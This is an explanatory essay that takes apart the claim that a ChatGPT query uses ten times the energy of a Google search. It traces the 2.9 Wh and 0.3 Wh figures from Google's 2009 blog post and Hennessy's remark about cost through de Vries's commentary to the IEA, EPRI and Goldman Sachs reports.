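# Why "ten times a Google search" is a weak metric for the energy cost of AI queries

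## What an energy figure for one query has to count

Since 2023, people have often summed up the energy cost of AI chatbots by saying that a question to ChatGPT uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search. The usual numbers behind this claim appear in *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US nonprofit. It gives 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request and about 0.3 watt-hours for a traditional Google query. The International Energy Agency used the same pair in its *Electricity 2024* report, according to S&P Global, and Trindade Pereira (2025), in *ChatGPT, Deepseek & Co*, repeated the claim for readers of the broadcaster Euronews. Each of the two numbers in the ratio has its own date, method and list of what it counts.

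Both numbers are amounts of energy. A watt is a rate of one joule per second, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. The 2.9 Wh in the claim would power a 10-watt LED bulb for a little over 17 minutes, and the 0.3 Wh would power it for just under two.

### From a typed question to an answer

A prompt is one message typed by a person. It travels over the internet to the provider's network, which passes it to a machine in a data centre. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a machine at Google as a host with ordinary processors and memory, plus one or more trays of accelerators. Accelerators are specialised chips, such as Nvidia GPUs or Google's TPUs, that do most of the computing. Other models may also handle the prompt, for instance to classify it or choose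 which model should answer.

Software then cuts the text into tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word, such as "un-", "break" or "able" (Garland and Heneghan, 2026, *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*). In *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the average OpenAI token at three quarters of a word, so a 90-word question comes to about 120 tokens.

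*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. In prefill, the accelerators process the entire input in one pass through the model and store intermediate results for every token. In decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer of 400 tokens takes roughly 400 passes. Decode therefore often accounts for most of the energy, as a Microsoft paper, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), points out. Prefill's share rises when someone uploads a long document, because there is more input to process.

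The amount of arithmetic in a pass depends on the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. Each output token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter, meaning every parameter the model uses to produce that token. In a "dense" model, all parameters are active. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, which contain specialist sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Each token therefore takes about 74 billion operations, compared with 1.3 trillion for a dense model of the same total size. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that the accelerators still have to hold every parameter in memory, so a model with a large total needs more chips even if few of its parameters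 are active.

Dividing the number of operations an answer needs by a chip's top speed gives the shortest time the work could take. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A 300-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 needs about 22 trillion, which would take one chip about a fiftieth of a second at that speed. Real services are much slower, largely because the chips must keep reading parameters from memory, which leaves their arithmetic units idle. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a service uses. At a utilisation of one tenth, the same answer takes ten times as much chip time as it would at full speed.

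The main way to raise utilisation is batching, in which the server processes many users' requests together and reads the parameters once to produce a token for each. The requests need not start and end together. In an example from the online note *Continuous batching*, three requests start at once. When the shortest finishes, a new request can take its place while the other two continue. With the older method, the new request would have to wait for the whole batch to finish.

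Accelerator memory limits batch size because it has to hold each request's intermediate results, which take up more space for longer texts. Long answers therefore shrink the batch, which lowers utilisation and raises the energy per token, so an answer ten times as long can use well over ten times the energy. Larger batches also slow each user's reply, so a provider that promises quick responses has to use smaller ones.

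The machine draws power over a stretch of time for all the queries in a batch, so the electricity used for a single answer isn't measured separately. Any figure for one query depends on how someone chose to divide the total.

### The basic relation

In words, the division looks like this:

energy per query = (power of the machines × time they are occupied ÷ queries served in that time) × PUE

The energy per query is *E* = (*P* × *t* ÷ *n*) × PUE, where *P* is power, *t* is time, *n* is the number of queries and PUE is the data center's power usage effectiveness. With power in watts, *E* is in watt-hours if time is in hours and in joules if time is in seconds.

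Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The difference goes mostly to cooling and to losses in converting power. Google's data centres average 1.09, according to Elsworth and colleagues. EPRI puts computing equipment at 40 to 50 percent of a data centre's consumption as a general rule, which would mean a PUE of 2 or more. The choice of data centre alone can therefore nearly double the energy figure for a query.

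The energy used per query depends on how busy the server is. Suppose a server in a data centre with a PUE of 1.1 draws 10,000 watts for an hour and answers 20,000 queries. Each query's share is 0.5 Wh, or 0.55 Wh with the data centre's overhead. At night, the server might draw 7,000 watts and answer only 5,000 queries in an hour, which raises each query's share to 1.4 Wh, or 1.54 Wh with overhead. Each query then uses nearly three times as much energy, even if users ask the same questions.

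A company can calculate the energy per query from its own measurements. Elsworth and colleagues add up the electricity used by all the machines allocated to a model over a day or longer, then divide by the number of prompts. Outsiders have to calculate the processing time. Garland and Heneghan multiply the number of input tokens by a processing time per input token, do the same for output tokens, and multiply the sum by the power. Oviedo and colleagues divide the number of output tokens by the tokens per second that a fully loaded server delivers to all its users, so the speed they use already accounts for queries sharing the server in a batch.

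Energy per token is a tempting substitute for energy per query, but the two can move in opposite directions. Vellaisamy and colleagues show why with a simple formula for a batch in which every answer has *N* tokens:

*E*(*N*) = *E*(fixed) + *N* × *E*(step)

The fixed part covers prefill and setting up the answer, and the step part is the energy needed to produce one more token for every query in the batch. For example, a batch of ten queries might use 1,000 joules for the fixed part and 10 joules per step (these figures are also invented). With answers of 100 tokens, the batch uses 2,000 joules, which is 200 per query and 2 per token. With answers of 1,000 tokens, it uses 11,000 joules, which is 1,100 per query but only 1.1 per token. Measured by energy per token, the long answers look almost twice as efficient, although each query uses more than five times as much electricity.

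### Where the counting stops

The relation does not specify which machines belong in *P*. What an energy figure counts is its measurement boundary, and differences in this boundary are one reason published figures for a single query vary by orders of magnitude. Elsworth and colleagues include the accelerators, the host's processors and memory, and the data centre's overhead. They also include idle machines, which use electricity because a service that has to answer promptly keeps spare capacity running for sudden peaks and breakdowns. They leave out the user's phone or laptop, the networks outside Google, data storage and model training.

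Ostrovsky's July 2026 guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which Google's figure excludes. Many measurements count only the accelerators. When outsiders can't see a company's idle machines, they have to use a multiplier to account for them. Oviedo and colleagues use 1.31 when they scale up to a whole fleet. Garland and Heneghan adopt that multiplier and break it down into 1.08 for uneven demand over the day, 1.10 for networking and 1.10 for spare machines. They describe the allowances for demand and spare machines as illustrative assumptions.

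### What counts as one query

The *n* in the relation is also unsettled. Oviedo and colleagues define a query as one text prompt and the model's one output, which they call the most common definition. This fits a simple chatbot well, but it fits less well when a service does more than one thing with a message. In that case, three units need separate names.

A prompt is what a person types, and "query" usually means the same thing. A model call is one pass of input through a model and the complete output it returns, including every token-by-token step of decoding. A session is a whole conversation, or everything an AI system does on one job. Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym and then leaves has used one prompt, one call and one session. Someone who asks an agent, a system in which a model works through a task in many steps, to find and fix a bug in a program also types one prompt, but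 the agent may plan, search the files, read what it finds and try a repair, making a new model call for each step.

Garland and Heneghan count an institution's model calls by starting with the messages people send and adding the calls that follow from them. If 1,000 messages come in, one in ten starts an automated workflow, and each workflow makes eight further calls, the models handle 1,800 calls for 1,000 prompts. Some calls happen without a prompt, such as those that generate suggestions in a programming tool while its user types. Energy per prompt and energy per call are therefore quite different numbers, though either could be called "energy per query".

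Even a single call can vary greatly in size. A reasoning model generates a long intermediate text before it answers, and the accelerators have to produce those tokens whether or not the user reads them. The input can be anything from a five-word question to a book-length report. It also grows with every turn, because a chatbot normally needs the earlier messages to follow the conversation. The service can avoid much of the repeated work by storing the results of prefill. Epoch AI therefore counts the energy for reading a long document once, at the start of the session, which makes its figure for the first prompt far higher than for the second.

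### Typical queries and total energy

The "average" energy of a query can mean the median or the mean, and the two can differ widely when most queries are short and a few are very long. The median is the middle value when queries are ranked by energy use, and the mean is the total energy divided by the number of queries. If nine queries use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth, a long research task, uses 8.2 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh. The total is 10 Wh, so the mean is 1 Wh, which is five times the median and not close to what any of the ten queries uses.

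Elsworth and colleagues chose the median for Google's figure because a few extreme prompts can pull the mean far from the energy a typical user's prompt uses. That is a fair reason if the aim is to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying the median by the number of queries gives the wrong total. In the example, ten times the median is 2 Wh, a fifth of what the ten queries used. Ten times the mean gives the exact total, however uneven the mixture.

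Garland and Heneghan found this slip in a *Washington Post* article on students' use of chatbots. The article compared a median query with one second of microwave cooking, then equated a hundred questions with heating a burrito. Scaling up to a hundred questions required the mean for the kinds of questions the students asked and the number of model calls those questions set off. EPRI does not specify whether its 2.9 Wh "per ChatGPT request" is a mean or a median, although the comparison with a search invites readers to use it both for a single request and for the total of many.

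## The web-search figure: a company statement from 2009

The 0.3 Wh that EPRI compared with the chatbot's 2.9 Wh originated in a Google blog post. Urs Hölzle, then the company's senior vice president of operations, published the post on 11 January 2009 to rebut a newspaper story.

### Seven grams or a fifth of a gram

That day *The Sunday Times* reported that two Google searches on a desktop computer could produce about as much carbon dioxide as boiling a kettle for tea. It gave 7 g for a typical search and 15 g for the kettle, and credited the research to Alex Wissner-Gross, a Harvard physicist. The blog post *Googling not green?* (2009) reproduces two more estimates from the story. John Buckley, who ran a British environmental consultancy, estimated 1 to 10 g, depending on whether the user had to start a PC. Chris Goodall, who writes about climate technology, estimated 7 to 10 g, assuming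 fifteen minutes of computer use. Buckley also estimated that running a PC produces 40 to 80 g an hour, or 10 to 20 g in fifteen minutes, so the PC alone could account for all of Goodall's figure.

Wissner-Gross said the next day that the 7 g figure was not his. In TechNewsWorld's *Harvard Physicist Sets Record Straight on Internet Carbon Study*, he explained that his study never mentioned Google and had found that visiting a website produces about 20 milligrams of CO2 per second. At that rate, producing 7 g would take almost six minutes. He also told Buderi (2009), in *Tempest in a Tea Kettle*, that for the small sites he had studied, most of the energy is used on the visitor's side.

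Bemowski (2009) pointed out in *Google's Rebuttal to Search Statistic Only Half the Story* that the denial was incomplete. A commentary that Wissner-Gross wrote to go with the article gave 5 to 10 g per search and cited "publicly available information", which was a blog where Rolf Kersten had estimated 6.8 g. *The Sunday Times* later accepted Google's figure of 0.2 g and explained that its own figure was for a search that might take several attempts and last several minutes.

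Willison (2009), a programmer who commented on the dispute on his blog, had a different explanation. He thought the 7 g included Google's spare capacity, while the 0.2 g covered only the servers working on the query. Google's later disclosures make it unlikely that spare capacity explains the whole gap. According to The Tech's *Google defends its huge use of electricity* (2011), the company emitted just under 1.5 million tonnes of carbon in 2010 and handled more than a billion searches a day. Dividing all of those emissions, including those from YouTube, Gmail and the offices, by the number of searches gives about 4 g each. Most likely, a good part of the 7 g came from the user's own computer.

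### What the 0.3 Wh covers

Google (2009) put the average query at 0.0003 kWh, or about 1 kilojoule, which is the 0.3 Wh people still quote. Hölzle said this included the work of the servers that handle a query, each for a few thousandths of a second, and work done before the search starts, such as building the index of web pages that the engine consults.

He did not give the number of servers, their power, or how he had divided the index's energy use among searches. Nor did he say whether the figure included cooling, idle machines or the network. He gave only one of the quantities needed to calculate energy per query, the rough working time per server.

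Hölzle did claim that a user's PC uses more energy in the time it takes to do a search than Google uses to answer it. This works for a PC drawing 100 watts, which uses 0.3 Wh in about 11 seconds, if the time includes typing the question and looking over the results. If the time includes only the wait for results, which Hölzle put at less than 0.2 seconds for a typical search, the PC would have to draw about 5,400 watts to use that much energy.

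Four months later, in Google's *Energy and the Internet* (2009), Hölzle repeated the 1 kilojoule and the 0.2 g. This time he wrote that the PC would "likely" use more energy than Google. He also compared carbon emissions, equating a glass of orange juice with 1,050 searches, a five-mile car trip with 10,000 and a cheeseburger with 15,000. He wrote that Google's engineers had "crunched the numbers", but he did not show their calculations.

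The figure came up again in September 2011, when Google first disclosed its total electricity use, a continuous 260 million watts. MIT Technology Review's *What It Takes to Power Google* (2011) gives 0.3 Wh for an average search alongside that total. Popular Science's *Google Releases its Energy Consumption Numbers* (2011) reported that searches took 12.5 million of the 260 million watts. This is almost certainly the 0.3 Wh figure restated, not a separate measurement, because a billion searches a day at 0.3 Wh each use exactly 12.5 million watts.

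Google's total electricity use sets an upper limit of about 6 Wh per search, assuming a billion searches a day and no other use of the electricity. Where the true figure fell between 0.3 and 6 Wh depended on how Google divided its shared machines among search, video and mail, which outsiders could not check.

### What has changed since

Data centres now use much less electricity to do the same work. *Estimating the Increase in Emissions caused by AI-augmented Search* (2024), a preprint by Wim Vanderbauwhede, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, collects the trends for the 2010s. Servers' energy intensity fell by a factor of four, the number of servers per workload by a factor of five, and storage drives' energy use per terabyte by a factor of almost ten. The 0.3 Wh figure is therefore too high for a 2009-style search run today.

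But search engines have also taken on more work. In 2009 they mostly compared the words of a query with the words on a page. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues note in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) that search engines now use Transformers, the type of neural network that chatbots also use. Language models can rewrite the query, rank the results or summarise them.

*Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (Porat and Yom-Tov, 2026) gives an idea of how much energy ranking alone can add to a search. In its experiment, an ordinary keyword engine fetched documents for 50 test queries, and DeepSeek-V3 scored the documents for relevance. Scoring the full set took about 12.9 million joules (3,600 Wh) per query. When a small predictive model replaced most of the scoring, DeepSeek read only 100 documents and the energy fell to 430,000 joules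 (about 120 Wh), which is still about 400 times the energy of the 2009 search.

These figures don't reflect Google's energy use. The model was very large, and the researchers accessed it over the internet, so they had to estimate its consumption from public performance data. But the figures show that the electricity used by a search can vary enormously once a language model is involved. Even so, Porat and Yom-Tov open their paper with the old comparison of 0.3 Wh and 2.9 Wh.

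Since 2024 Google has placed AI-written summaries called AI Overviews at the top of many results pages. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face said in Scientific American's *What Do Google's AI Answers Cost the Environment?* that generating text takes about 30 times as much energy as extracting it from a source. By 2025 Google was running an AI operation with every search request, according to the Ars Technica article *Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x*. Dividing the energy of a chat by that of a current Google search therefore partly compares one language model's energy use with another's.

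The ten-times claim has persisted despite these changes. In June 2026 the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA ran 商傳媒's *Google AI搜尋耗能是傳統十倍 面臨AI發展與環保兩難* (2026), whose headline puts the energy use of Google's AI search at ten times that of traditional search. The article also quotes Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a prompt to its Gemini chatbot and adds that an AI Overview uses the same amount, but it does not mention that 0.24 Wh is less than the 0.3 Wh behind the ten-times claim.

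Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft found no public update to Google's search figure. They think 0.3 Wh probably overstates the energy used by a web search today, and they use it only as a rough historical reference. They are probably right about a plain page of links. It's hard to tell for a page with an AI answer on top, because if an Overview uses 0.24 Wh, the whole page may again use close to 0.3 Wh.

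### Dividing by a smaller search

Vanderbauwhede made the best-known independent attempt at a newer number. He started from Google's 0.0003 kWh and adjusted it for better data centres and better servers:

0.0003 × (1.1 ÷ 1.16) × (1 ÷ 6.70) = 0.0000424 kWh, or about 0.042 Wh

The first fraction reflects the fall in PUE from 1.16 to 1.1. The 6.70 is his estimate of how much more efficient hardware became in twelve years, extrapolated from a 4.17-fold gain between 2010 and 2018. He chose twelve years rather than fourteen because servers last about four years, so the average machine is two years old.

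The extrapolation is rough. A 4.17-fold gain over eight years compounds to 8.5-fold over twelve, not 6.70-fold, which would lower the energy per search to about 0.033 Wh. Vanderbauwhede acknowledged that this energy might have fallen by as much as a factor of ten. A bigger weakness is that his 0.042 Wh is the energy needed to run a 2009 search on newer servers, without the neural ranking or AI summaries added since. It also depends on what Hölzle counted or left out.

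Vanderbauwhede gathered five published estimates of ChatGPT's energy use, most of them between 1.2 and 6.8 Wh per query, and divided each by his search figure. He averaged the ratios in four ways, with results from 48 to 88, and concluded that a ChatGPT query uses 50 to 90 times as much energy as a search, with 60 the most likely. In a January 2025 update to his earlier article, *Emissions from ChatGPT are much higher than from conventional search (updated)* (2023), he suggested that a GPT-4 style model could reach 200 times the energy of a search.

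The "sixty times" and "ten times" ratios are based on nearly the same amount of electricity per chat. Sixty times 0.042 Wh is about 2.5 Wh, a little less than EPRI's 2.9 Wh. The ratios differ mainly because they use different figures for a search. Against Google's original 0.3 Wh, Vanderbauwhede's chatbot would use only eight or nine times as much electricity as a search.

Rounding alone can change the ratio. Vanderbauwhede also compared a search with a query to BLOOM, an openly available language model that used 914 kWh to answer 230,768 requests, or about 4 Wh each. He reported a ratio of 75, which matches the rounded emissions of 1.5 g and 0.02 g, but his unrounded energy figures give 93.

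Newer chatbot estimates are much lower than 2.9 Wh, but the choice of search figure matters just as much for them. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimates that a short query to OpenAI's GPT-4o uses 0.42 Wh, about 40 percent more than the 0.30 Wh it uses for a Google search. The table shows how the ratio changes for this estimate and two others with Vanderbauwhede's search figure instead.

| Energy per chatbot query | Divided by 0.3 Wh (Google, 2009) | Divided by 0.042 Wh (Vanderbauwhede) |
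|---|---|---|
| 2.9 Wh (EPRI) | 9.7 | 68 |
| 0.42 Wh (*How Hungry is AI?*) | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.24 Wh (Google, Gemini prompt) | 0.8 | 5.7 |

The middle row also gives a ratio of about ten, but this is a coincidence and doesn't support the original claim, because the chat and search figures in that row are each about seven times smaller than the usual pair. ITPro's headline *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* equates a Gemini prompt with a basic search. As the bottom row shows, that is fair if we use the 2009 figure for a search, but the prompt uses nearly six times as much energy as a search if we use Vanderbauwhede's.

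### Whether a chat and a search do the same job

People don't always use search engines and chatbots for the same things. Porat and Yom-Tov cite a survey of 100 Americans that found they preferred search engines for factual questions and language models for subjective or language-heavy tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter would not otherwise have typed the letter into Google, so comparing the energy cost of that request with that of a search has little meaning.

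When a chatbot and a search engine can do the same task, the task rarely takes just one search. In a 2012 user study, *Ordinary Search Engine Users Carrying Out Complex Search Tasks*, people entered an average of 2.1 queries for a simple task and 6.4 for a complex one. At 0.3 Wh per query, the complex task uses about 1.9 Wh. A single 2.9 Wh chatbot prompt that completed the same task would use only about one and a half times as much. But a chat may also take several prompts, and the comparison has to include them all.

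In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked 90 people to pick the better of two cars for a delivery business, five times each. They randomly gave each person either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. People averaged 2.5 queries per task with the search engine and 1.9 with the language model. If each language-model query used ten times the energy of a search, the language model would use 7.6 times as much energy per task. The saving in queries was modest, perhaps because the tool could not hold a conversation, so people had to start afresh with each query.

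The saving in time was larger, with each task taking 1.6 minutes instead of 3.4. A laptop drawing 30 watts (an assumed figure) uses 0.9 Wh in 1.8 minutes, as much as three searches at Google's 2009 rate. That energy is saved only if the person then closes the laptop.

People can also use chatbots in addition to search. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), a study of university students solving academic problems, those who used only a GPT chatbot finished in about 19 minutes, and those who used only Google took about 24. Students who used both took 30 minutes and had the most accurate answers. The study did not measure electricity, but for these students the chatbot supplemented search at least as much as it replaced it.

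## How a remark about cost became a claim about energy

The chatbot's side of the ratio began as a statement about money. Google had published its 0.3 Wh as an energy figure, but OpenAI had published no figure for ChatGPT's electricity use when people started asking about it in early 2023.

### Ten times the cost

In February 2023 Microsoft announced that it would build OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and analysts began to estimate what it would cost Google to do the same. Reuters' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023) paraphrases John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, as saying in an interview that an exchange with a large language model "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". Hennessy expected the expense to fall quickly and called the cost of inference "a couple year problem at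 worst".

The rest of the story is also about money. Analysts thought the technology could add several billion dollars to Alphabet's expenses, compared with a net income of nearly $60 billion in 2022. They attributed this mostly to the price of chips, which companies have to recover over several years, and also to electricity. The Reuters story includes no energy figure and no explanation of how Hennessy arrived at ten.

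Other figures in the story imply a smaller ratio. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that each of Google's 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 cost about a fifth of a cent. It projected that Google's expenses could rise by $6 billion if a ChatGPT-like model answered half of those searches with 50-word answers. That would add about 0.36 cents per query, bringing the total to 0.56 cents, or 2.8 times the cost of an ordinary search. Richard Socher, who ran the search engine You.com, said that adding AI chat and other generative features had raised its expenses by 30 to 50 percent.

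One pair of cost figures does give a ratio of ten. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the cost of ChatGPT at a couple of cents or more per conversation, and two cents is ten times the fifth of a cent for a search. Hennessy may have had a comparison like this in mind, but that is a guess. If he did, he was comparing a whole conversation, which can contain many prompts, with a single search.

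### From ten times the cost to 3 Wh

Eight months later the ratio reappeared in the energy journal *Joule*. *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a commentary by Alex de Vries (2023), estimates how much electricity AI might come to use. It quotes the phrase about cost from Reuters and notes that a standard Google search "reportedly" uses 0.3 Wh. Ten times 0.3 Wh "suggests", de Vries wrote, about 3 Wh per interaction with a language model.

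He then checked this against a second estimate. *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, had modelled the cost of running ChatGPT and estimated that it needed 3,617 servers. If those servers ran at full power all day and handled 195 million requests, each request would use "at most" 2.9 Wh. De Vries wrote that the two figures aligned, and added that a measurement of the open model BLOOM, at about 4 Wh per request, was close to his estimates for AI-powered search.

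The estimates of 2.9 Wh and 3 Wh support each other less than they seem to. The 2.9 Wh figure is a ceiling because it assumes that servers draw full power around the clock, which real servers rarely do. If that ceiling is right, the 3 Wh figure, which is meant as a central estimate, is slightly too high.

The agreement also depends on the 2009 search figure, so it holds only if a Google search used as much electricity in 2023 as in 2009. Multiplying Vanderbauwhede's adjusted figure of 0.042 Wh for a search on newer hardware by Hennessy's factor of ten gives 0.42 Wh, about a seventh of the server estimate.

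It is also unclear how independent the two methods are. Patel and Ahmad noted that their model was consistent with Altman's public remarks about cost. Hennessy had no inside view of OpenAI either, and both Altman's remarks and the SemiAnalysis estimate were public before his interview appeared. Reuters cites SemiAnalysis in the same story. If Hennessy based his ratio on what people in the industry were saying that month, both methods drew on some of the same information.

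### Why a cost ratio need not be an energy ratio

A query's electricity use equals the money spent on electricity divided by its price, and the money spent on electricity is only a share of the query's total cost. If a chatbot and a search engine pay the same price for electricity, then:

energy ratio = cost ratio × (electricity's share of the chatbot query's cost ÷ electricity's share of the search's cost)

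The cost ratio between an AI query and a Google search equals the energy ratio only if electricity makes up the same share of both costs. De Vries gave no reason to expect equal shares, and the SemiAnalysis figures he used for his second estimate suggest that the shares differ.

Patel and Ahmad put the cost of a ChatGPT query at 0.36 cents. They assumed that each GPU costs a dollar an hour and divided the daily bill among the queries, so this figure covers only computing. For a Google search they gave 1.06 cents, which they got by dividing the expenses of the whole business among all searches. Those expenses include staff, web crawling and the roughly $20 billion that they estimated Google paid to be the default search engine on Apple's products. On these figures, a ChatGPT query costs about a third as much as a search.

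The table shows what happens if we multiply 0.3 Wh by each available cost ratio, as de Vries did with Hennessy's.

| Source of the cost ratio | Chatbot query | Search | Ratio | Ratio × 0.3 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hennessy | not given | not given | 10 | 3 Wh |
| Morgan Stanley | 0.56 cents | 0.2 cents | 2.8 | 0.84 Wh |
| SemiAnalysis for the chat, Morgan Stanley for the search | 0.36 cents | 0.2 cents | 1.8 | 0.54 Wh |
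| SemiAnalysis | 0.36 cents | 1.06 cents | 0.34 | 0.10 Wh |

The last row makes no sense as an energy estimate, because payments to Apple use no electricity in a data centre. Hennessy was probably thinking of computing costs, which are a better guide to energy. But these are mostly the price of hardware, and chatbots and searches run on different hardware. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 2.9 Wh for a chat costs 0.029 cents, or 8 percent of SemiAnalysis's 0.36 cents. The 0.3 Wh for a search costs 0.003 cents, or 1.5 percent of Morgan Stanley's 0.2 cents.

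With shares like those, a query that costs ten times as much as a search would use more than fifty times as much electricity. This shows that treating a cost ratio as an energy ratio could overstate or understate a chatbot's electricity use, and we can't tell which from Hennessy's remark. The example isn't evidence for a higher ratio, since the shares are calculated from the two energy figures in question.

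The cost estimates were rough. Morgan Stanley assumed 50-word answers and SemiAnalysis assumed answers of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, yet both arrived at 0.36 cents. Patel and Ahmad called estimating ChatGPT's costs "a tricky proposition" because so much about the service was unknown, and they invited readers to challenge their assumptions.

### What de Vries warned about

De Vries was more careful than most of the people who later quoted him. He hedged with "suggests" and "at most", and he thought his most alarming scenario, in which every Google search becomes an exchange with a language model, was unlikely to happen quickly. The servers for that could use 29.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about as much electricity as Ireland uses. But Nvidia couldn't deliver the 512,821 servers required, which would cost about $100 billion, and writing that sum off over three years would consume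 most of Google Search's estimated operating profit.

He preferred to estimate AI's electricity use from Nvidia's sales. The 100,000 AI servers Nvidia was expected to deliver in 2023 would use 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year at full capacity, which he called "almost negligible" next to the 205 TWh that data centres were using. By 2027, with 1.5 million servers shipped a year, the figure could be 85 to 134 TWh. He pointed out that real servers would run below full capacity, but that cooling would add to the total. He warned against very optimistic and very pessimistic expectations, and suggested that regulators require companies to disclose more.

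These warnings are mostly about totals. He did not caution readers that Hennessy had been talking about money, although the quotation includes the word "cost". He also did not point out that the search figure was fourteen years old, although his reference list gives its date.

De Vries also made an error that roughly tripled one of his per-query figures. He estimated that an AI-powered Google search would use 6.9 to 8.9 Wh, and the upper end is based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of 512,821 servers. Patel and Ahmad had calculated that number for 320,000 searches a second, which is 27.6 billion a day, but de Vries divided the servers' daily electricity, 80 gigawatt-hours, by 9 billion searches. Dividing by 27.6 billion gives 2.9 Wh, the same as for a ChatGPT request, as expected from a scenario that scaled ChatGPT up to the size of Google.

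### Three institutions, one commentary

In 2024 the claim began to appear in reports by large institutions. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy, used the usual figures of 0.3 and 2.9 Wh in its *Electricity 2024*. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces the passage, which describes a possible "tenfold increase" in the electricity demand of search tools if they adopted AI fully.

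The passage gives no source for the two figures, but the numbers around them suggest they came from de Vries. Both texts give 9 billion daily searches, a 95 percent market share for Nvidia and 100,000 servers. The IEA puts those servers' electricity use at 7.3 TWh a year, halfway between de Vries's 5.7 and 8.9. De Vries wrote that the servers "could consume up to" those amounts, whereas the IEA wrote that they "consume" 7.3 TWh on average.

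The agency estimated that AI in every search would take almost 10 TWh of additional electricity a year. Multiplying 2.9 Wh by 9 billion searches a day gives 9.5 TWh, about a third of the 29.2 TWh in de Vries's version of the same scenario. The two estimates differ because they assume different numbers of searches.

In May 2024 EPRI published the white paper that many later articles cite. Its summary gives the two figures and "10x" without a reference, but the main text cites de Vries's commentary. EPRI dropped the "at most" and applied a figure for ChatGPT in early 2023 to "AI queries" in general. Its chart of electricity per request also repeats the range of 6.9 to 8.9 Wh for AI-powered search.

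EPRI credits the 29.2 TWh estimate to SemiAnalysis, although de Vries calculated it by converting a number of servers into electricity use. To readers who don't check the references, the estimate will seem to come from a source separate from de Vries.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs published its own version that month in *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand* (2024), which opens with the statement that a ChatGPT query needs "nearly 10 times as much electricity" as a Google search. It credits the IEA for the two figures behind this comparison.

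The press could then cite Goldman Sachs, the IEA or EPRI, all respectable sources. Rappler's *AI will account for 19% of data center power demand by 2028* (2024) credits Goldman Sachs with the ratio and the IEA with the watt-hours, as if one supported the other. Gizmodo Australia presents both energy figures as the IEA's own estimates. VentureBeat's *How AI's energy hunger upends its procurement strategy* credits EPRI, as does Trindade Pereira at Euronews. These articles name their sources, as readers usually want, but all of the credits lead back to the same few paragraphs in *Joule*.

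Some writers did report the cautious half of the commentary. Ritchie, in *What's the impact of artificial intelligence on energy demand?*, gives de Vries's estimate based on server sales and describes it as a tiny fraction of the 460 TWh used by data centres, transmission networks and cryptocurrency.

### The news articles, and two accounts of the origin

To measure how far the claim had spread, Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and read 100 of the articles published up to 11 April 2025. Of these, 53 percent gave the 3 Wh figure or said that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. Another 22 percent gave other precise figures, often comparisons with households or light bulbs, that the researchers thought probably came from the same 3 Wh. Only 5 percent explicitly called for transparency or caution.

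A search on that phrase will favour articles built around a number, so the shares do not describe all news coverage of AI and energy. A count of articles also doesn't measure how many people read them or believed the claim. The sample is still good evidence of what someone looking up the subject in early 2025 would have found, and the imbalance is so large that a somewhat different search term would be unlikely to reverse it.

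Luccioni and colleagues trace the claim to Hennessy's remark, de Vries's multiplication and Google's 2009 blog post. They object that Hennessy was speaking second-hand, since he had no connection with OpenAI or its computing supplier, Microsoft, and that the search figure is old. Both points are sound, but neither affects the estimate based on ChatGPT's servers.

Epoch AI instead traces the 3 Wh figure to de Vries's use of the SemiAnalysis estimate, without discussing Hennessy. It criticises the assumptions behind that estimate, above all the length of the answers.

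Each account describes half of the commentary. The half that Epoch AI describes matters more for the later reports, because the IEA, EPRI and Goldman Sachs all give 2.9 Wh, the figure calculated from servers, rather than the 3 Wh calculated from Hennessy's ratio. They could have divided 2.9 by 0.3 and got almost ten without his remark. His ratio made that result look confirmed, but he was talking about cost, so his remark isn't evidence that a query uses 2.9 Wh.

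### Old and new estimates averaged together

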